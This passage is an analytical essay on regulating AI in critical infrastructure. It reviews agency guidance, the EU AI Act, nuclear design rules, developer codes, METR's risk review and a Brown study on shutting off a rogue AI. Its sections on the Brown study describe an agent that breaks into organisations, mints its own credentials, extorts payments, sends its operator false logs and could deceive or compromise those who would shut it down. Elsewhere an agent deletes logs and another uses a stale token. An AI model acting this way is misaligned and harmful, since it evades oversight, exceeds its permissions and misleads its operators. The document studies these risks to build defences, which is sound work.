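Near misses are even harder to count. People learned of the bug in SpaceX's paging system because ESA had moved its satellite and said so publicly. A data centre operator has no similar reason to report that local controls rejected a dangerous setting from the AI, although these rejections would be the best available evidence of how often the AI is wrong. SpaceX already gives its regulator a count of manoeuvres every six months. Operators of other autonomous systems could publish how many commands the controller gave and how many times a limit, a monitor or a person overruled it. Remote Agent's engineers did something similar in 2000, when they reported the deadlock, the lost message and a count of all 580 problem reports from development.

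## Official guidance, surveys and forecasts on AI in critical infrastructure

Governments have started to ask operators to log their AI's commands, which operators must do before they can publish how often those commands are overruled. In voluntary guidance issued in December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries advised operators of critical infrastructure (systems such as power and water, whose loss would seriously harm a society) to log their AI systems' inputs and outputs.

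It appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

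Binding rules are either old or not yet in force. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but its most relevant parts don't apply until December 2027. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's basic design rules for reactors date from 1971 and do not mention AI, though they would apply to an AI controller.

| Document | Authority AI may hold | Treatment of errors | What must work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
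| CISA and partners, on industrial AI | Limited active control without a person in the loop; no safety decisions by language models | Operators should add the AI's failures to their safety procedures | Ordinary automation or manual control |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on agents | Low-risk tasks only, with no broad access to critical systems | Organisations should assume unexpected behaviour | A stop, a call to a person and a way to undo changes |
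| EU AI Act | No fixed limit, but extra duties for safety components | Systems must be resilient to errors and faults | A way to halt the AI in a safe state |
| US reactor design rules | No limit specific to AI | Designers must plan for failures, including shared software errors | A shutdown system that survives a failure of the control system |

### How much authority the documents allow

CISA and its partners describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. If the connection physically carries data in only one direction, it strictly limits the AI's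 authority. A language model receiving that data could still mislead an operator, but it couldn't open a valve itself.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They are less strict about other AI, but they want operators to limit active control without a person in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from a different sensor to trigger human intervention. This suits a water tank that takes an hour to fill, but it is poor protection for a power grid that can collapse in less than half a minute, so the threshold there has to trigger a relay instead.

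The guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concentrates on permissions, which the agencies say directly determine the risk an agent can introduce. In one example, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies' remedies include denying agents write access to logs, making credentials expire when the job ends, and requiring people to decide in advance which actions need approval. Expiring credentials might have saved PocketOS's database, since its agent found an old token that still worked.

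The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is harder to apply. The same document notes that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence, so some organisations would have to withdraw agents to comply. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, which suggests that low-risk use is a starting point. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the directorate (2026) again told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks. An operator could reasonably wonder what evidence would justify using agents for higher-risk tasks.

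The AI Act sets duties for companies but lets them decide how much authority to give an AI. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose malfunction endangers people or property. But one of its explanatory recitals describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read strictly, the recital would cover an AI that monitors water for too much chlorine but could leave out an AI that sets the dose. The definition supports a broader reading that includes both, which is sensible because the AI that sets the dose can do more harm.

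These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs an AI controller in 2027 may therefore not have to meet the duties for years.

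### What has to work when the AI is wrong

CISA and its partners call incidents inevitable, so operators who follow their guidance cannot claim that their AI will never fail. They tell operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They also want staff trained to check the AI against vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This is good advice because it addresses both reliance on a shared sensor and operators forgetting how to run the plant.

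Operators also need to know how many false alarms the AI will raise for each real one. Suppose a model checks 1,000 generators every month, of which one, on average, is about to fail. The model spots 95% of the failing generators and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Maintenance staff who have seen only "99% accurate" in the brochure will be surprised, and may start to ignore the alarms.

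In the agencies' own worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator breakdowns 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example omits the opposite error, in which the AI predicts no problem, the company has cut its routine inspections, and the generator fails. The AI can only read data, but managers may still give it a good deal of influence over what maintenance staff do.

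The agencies recommend that agents, by default, stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. As with spacecraft, this is safe only if the process can wait. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check tasks and several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Language models often make the same mistakes, so approval from several agents provides less assurance than the same number of independent checks would. A better recommendation in the same document is to set constraints that an agent cannot override.

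AI may also perform worst in the emergencies where operators most need help. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that systems built to handle uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their training assumptions. They recommend bounded autonomy for AI that acts on the physical world. Their argument is a good reason to test the fallback during a simulated regional blackout as well as under normal conditions.

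The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Designers may achieve this with technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but the Act does not require a backup. Its requirement for human oversight is firmer. People must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state, and the design must help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

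The nuclear rules go furthest, because they require designers to start by assuming a failure and then design for it. The system that shuts down a reactor must be separate enough from the ordinary controls that it still works fully if they fail. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also told designers of digital safety systems to consider a software error that disables every copy at once. If such an error could disable a safety function, they had to provide a different way to perform it that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Since 2023 the commission has also accepted arguments based on the size of the risk.

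These rules would suit many AI controllers outside the nuclear industry. The utility would have to prove that the plant would stay safe even if the AI took the most harmful action it could, but not that the AI was reliable. Proving such safety is much easier for a chlorine pump than for a national grid.

### Whether someone can always cut the power

The FAA made Honda consider what would happen if its disconnect failed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examines a similar question about how the US government could respond to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity quickly.

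They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | The AI's developer or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
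| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' hardware |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies | They miss one connection, or the legal powers don't fit |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

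Colgan and colleagues focus mostly on a moderately dangerous system, because they expect officials to disregard legal obstacles if civilisation is at stake. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself, demands payments disguised as consulting fees, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer can't shut the model down because it has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

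If nobody acts voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Cutting the grid supply afterwards may not stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. If a court takes two days to issue an order and the site has fuel for two more, the agent has four days to continue, far longer than the nine seconds PocketOS's agent needed.

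The six steps may not fail independently, so they may give less protection than their number suggests. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable system could cause several of the failures itself, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or compromising the computers that would carry it out. This is another form of common-cause failure, but here the common cause may be acting deliberately.

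The study covers American legal powers and contains little about systems that can copy themselves elsewhere faster than anyone can find them, beyond an acknowledgment that shutting them off probably wouldn't work. It also relies on legal analysis and a constructed scenario, since no American official has yet tried to cut off a rogue AI in this way. But anyone who cites the off switch as a reason to leave out other protections now has to explain how it would work. According to Colgan and colleagues, most current proposals address who should make the decision rather than how to carry it out.

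A water company can disconnect the AI from the pump more easily than it can cut the AI's power. A relay in the plant can return the pump to its ordinary controller wherever the AI is running, without a court order and without affecting the data centre's other customers. The relay protects only that plant and is useful only if the plant can run without the AI.

### What AI developers promise

*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) tells Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is close to the Ariane board's rule that engineers should treat software as faulty until shown otherwise.

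Anthropic puts this safeguard inside the model it is meant to guard against. This is a weakness because training that can give a model flawed values can also give it a flawed willingness to accept correction. The constitution may well make errors less likely, but an operator should treat it as part of the controller's quality and set a separate limit on the controller's authority.

Microsoft's draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that behaved this way would have stopped at PocketOS's credential problem. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there were no results to judge. It planned to use a revised version to guide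 development from 2027.

An outside assessment is more useful than either document for estimating the present risk. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in Anthropic's risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting on bad goals. METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

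Limited capability protects people in the way that Nauka's limited fuel supply protected the space station. The protection is real, but nobody chose it as a safeguard, and developers are working hard to make models more capable. A utility that installs a model in a control system today will probably replace it with a stronger one within a year or two. If the safety case depends on what the first model couldn't do, the utility has to make the case again. METR was also looking at catastrophic harm, so its judgement is of very little use for estimating how often a model will misread a pressure gauge.

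### The case for acting early, and what it costs

The strongest argument for stricter requirements now is that AI gets harder to remove from a system once people depend on it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber attacks ever since.

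Pendleton and colleagues propose that governments, companies and other organisations apply established ways of managing risky technology to AI in infrastructure. They want measures in place before AI becomes too deeply embedded to fix at a reasonable cost, and they think the present boom in AI spending can fund them.

These publications raise two problems that an operator looking at one plant would miss. First, a handful of companies supply most of the AI and cloud computing, so one faulty update could reach many utilities on the same day. Second, the companies that provide electricity, water and telecommunications increasingly depend on AI, which needs all three to run. After a large blackout, engineers might find that the software for restarting the grid runs in a data centre that has no power until the grid restarts. A utility can avoid this by installing a local copy of the essential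 software and a generator in advance.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. This undermines the fallback that CISA and its partners rely on, because a plan to return to manual control is of little use if the company has laid off the people who know how to do it. The requirement should therefore include enough trained staff on each shift, which costs much more than describing manual control in an emergency plan.

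Cost is a serious objection, especially for small operators. If an independent monitor, a fallback system and regular drills cost $200,000 a year, that would be 20 cents per person in a city of a million, but $100 per person in a town of 2,000. The town might do better to leave AI out of its control system. CISA and its partners ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and for a small plant it often will.

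Delay also causes harm that people tend to overlook, because nobody investigates an accident that an AI would have prevented. Suppose a system that predicts pump failures would prevent ten dangerous outages a year across a country. A review that delays it by two years allows 20 outages. If the review halves a 10% chance that a design error in the system will cause 100 outages, it prevents five on average and does more harm than good. If the system can also command the pumps, and an error could cause 1,000 outages, the same review prevents 50 on average. Heavier requirements therefore make sense for AI with a lot of authority but are hard to justify for AI with very little.

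Cautious rules that make every improvement expensive can leave operators with outdated equipment. Many American nuclear reactors kept analogue safety controls for decades, partly because getting digital ones approved was expensive and uncertain. The old equipment was safe, but spare parts became scarce, and the plants lacked the self-checking that digital systems can do.

Restrictions may also hamper defence against attackers. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) argues that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition wants the US government to help operators use AI defences in their plants. It is an industry group whose members include companies that sell industrial security, so it has a commercial interest, but a defender who waits for human approval at every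 step will be slow. Operators can handle this by limiting which systems an AI defence may act on without approval. For example, an agent could cut off an infected office laptop in seconds but need a person's approval to disconnect a pump controller.

### What surveys and forecasts add

The OT Cyber Coalition based its 18 recommendations on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. Roundtables are a good way to find problems, because one engineer who has seen an AI tool fail can tell the others about it, but they can't show how common those problems are. Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and people who attend a roundtable on AI security are unlikely to be typical.

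A sound survey would pick operators at random, from small towns as well as large cities, and ask about facts they can check, such as whether the AI can change a setting without approval and when the plant last ran without it. With 400 answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Opinions about whether AI is safe would be less useful, since operators who have never tested the fallback may be the most confident.

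In February 2026, the research company Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner published no method for reaching this date, so nobody can check whether it came from incident data, a model or analysts' judgment. The company also sells advice to companies that buy technology. Large blackouts already happen in G20 countries every few years. If misconfigured AI contributes to one, whether the forecast counts as correct will depend largely on whether investigators call the AI the cause or one of several.

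The event Gartner describes is plausible, and a utility should plan for it whether the chance of an error by 2028 is 50% or 2%. An operator who knows that the AI can open every breaker in a region already has enough reason to limit what it can do.

Expert judgement is most useful where there is no record to consult. Engineers and security agencies can describe a failure before it happens, as the Five Eyes agencies did with the agent that deletes the logs. They can also tell a credible fallback from one that exists only on paper. But they can't establish how often failures will happen or how many accidents their recommendations will prevent.

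Agreement between official documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all six agencies behind the advice on agents had signed the CISA-led guidance five months earlier. The two documents therefore represent little more than one opinion. Utilities could supply some of the missing evidence by disconnecting the AI for a day, at a quiet time and with extra staff on hand, and recording everything that stopped working.
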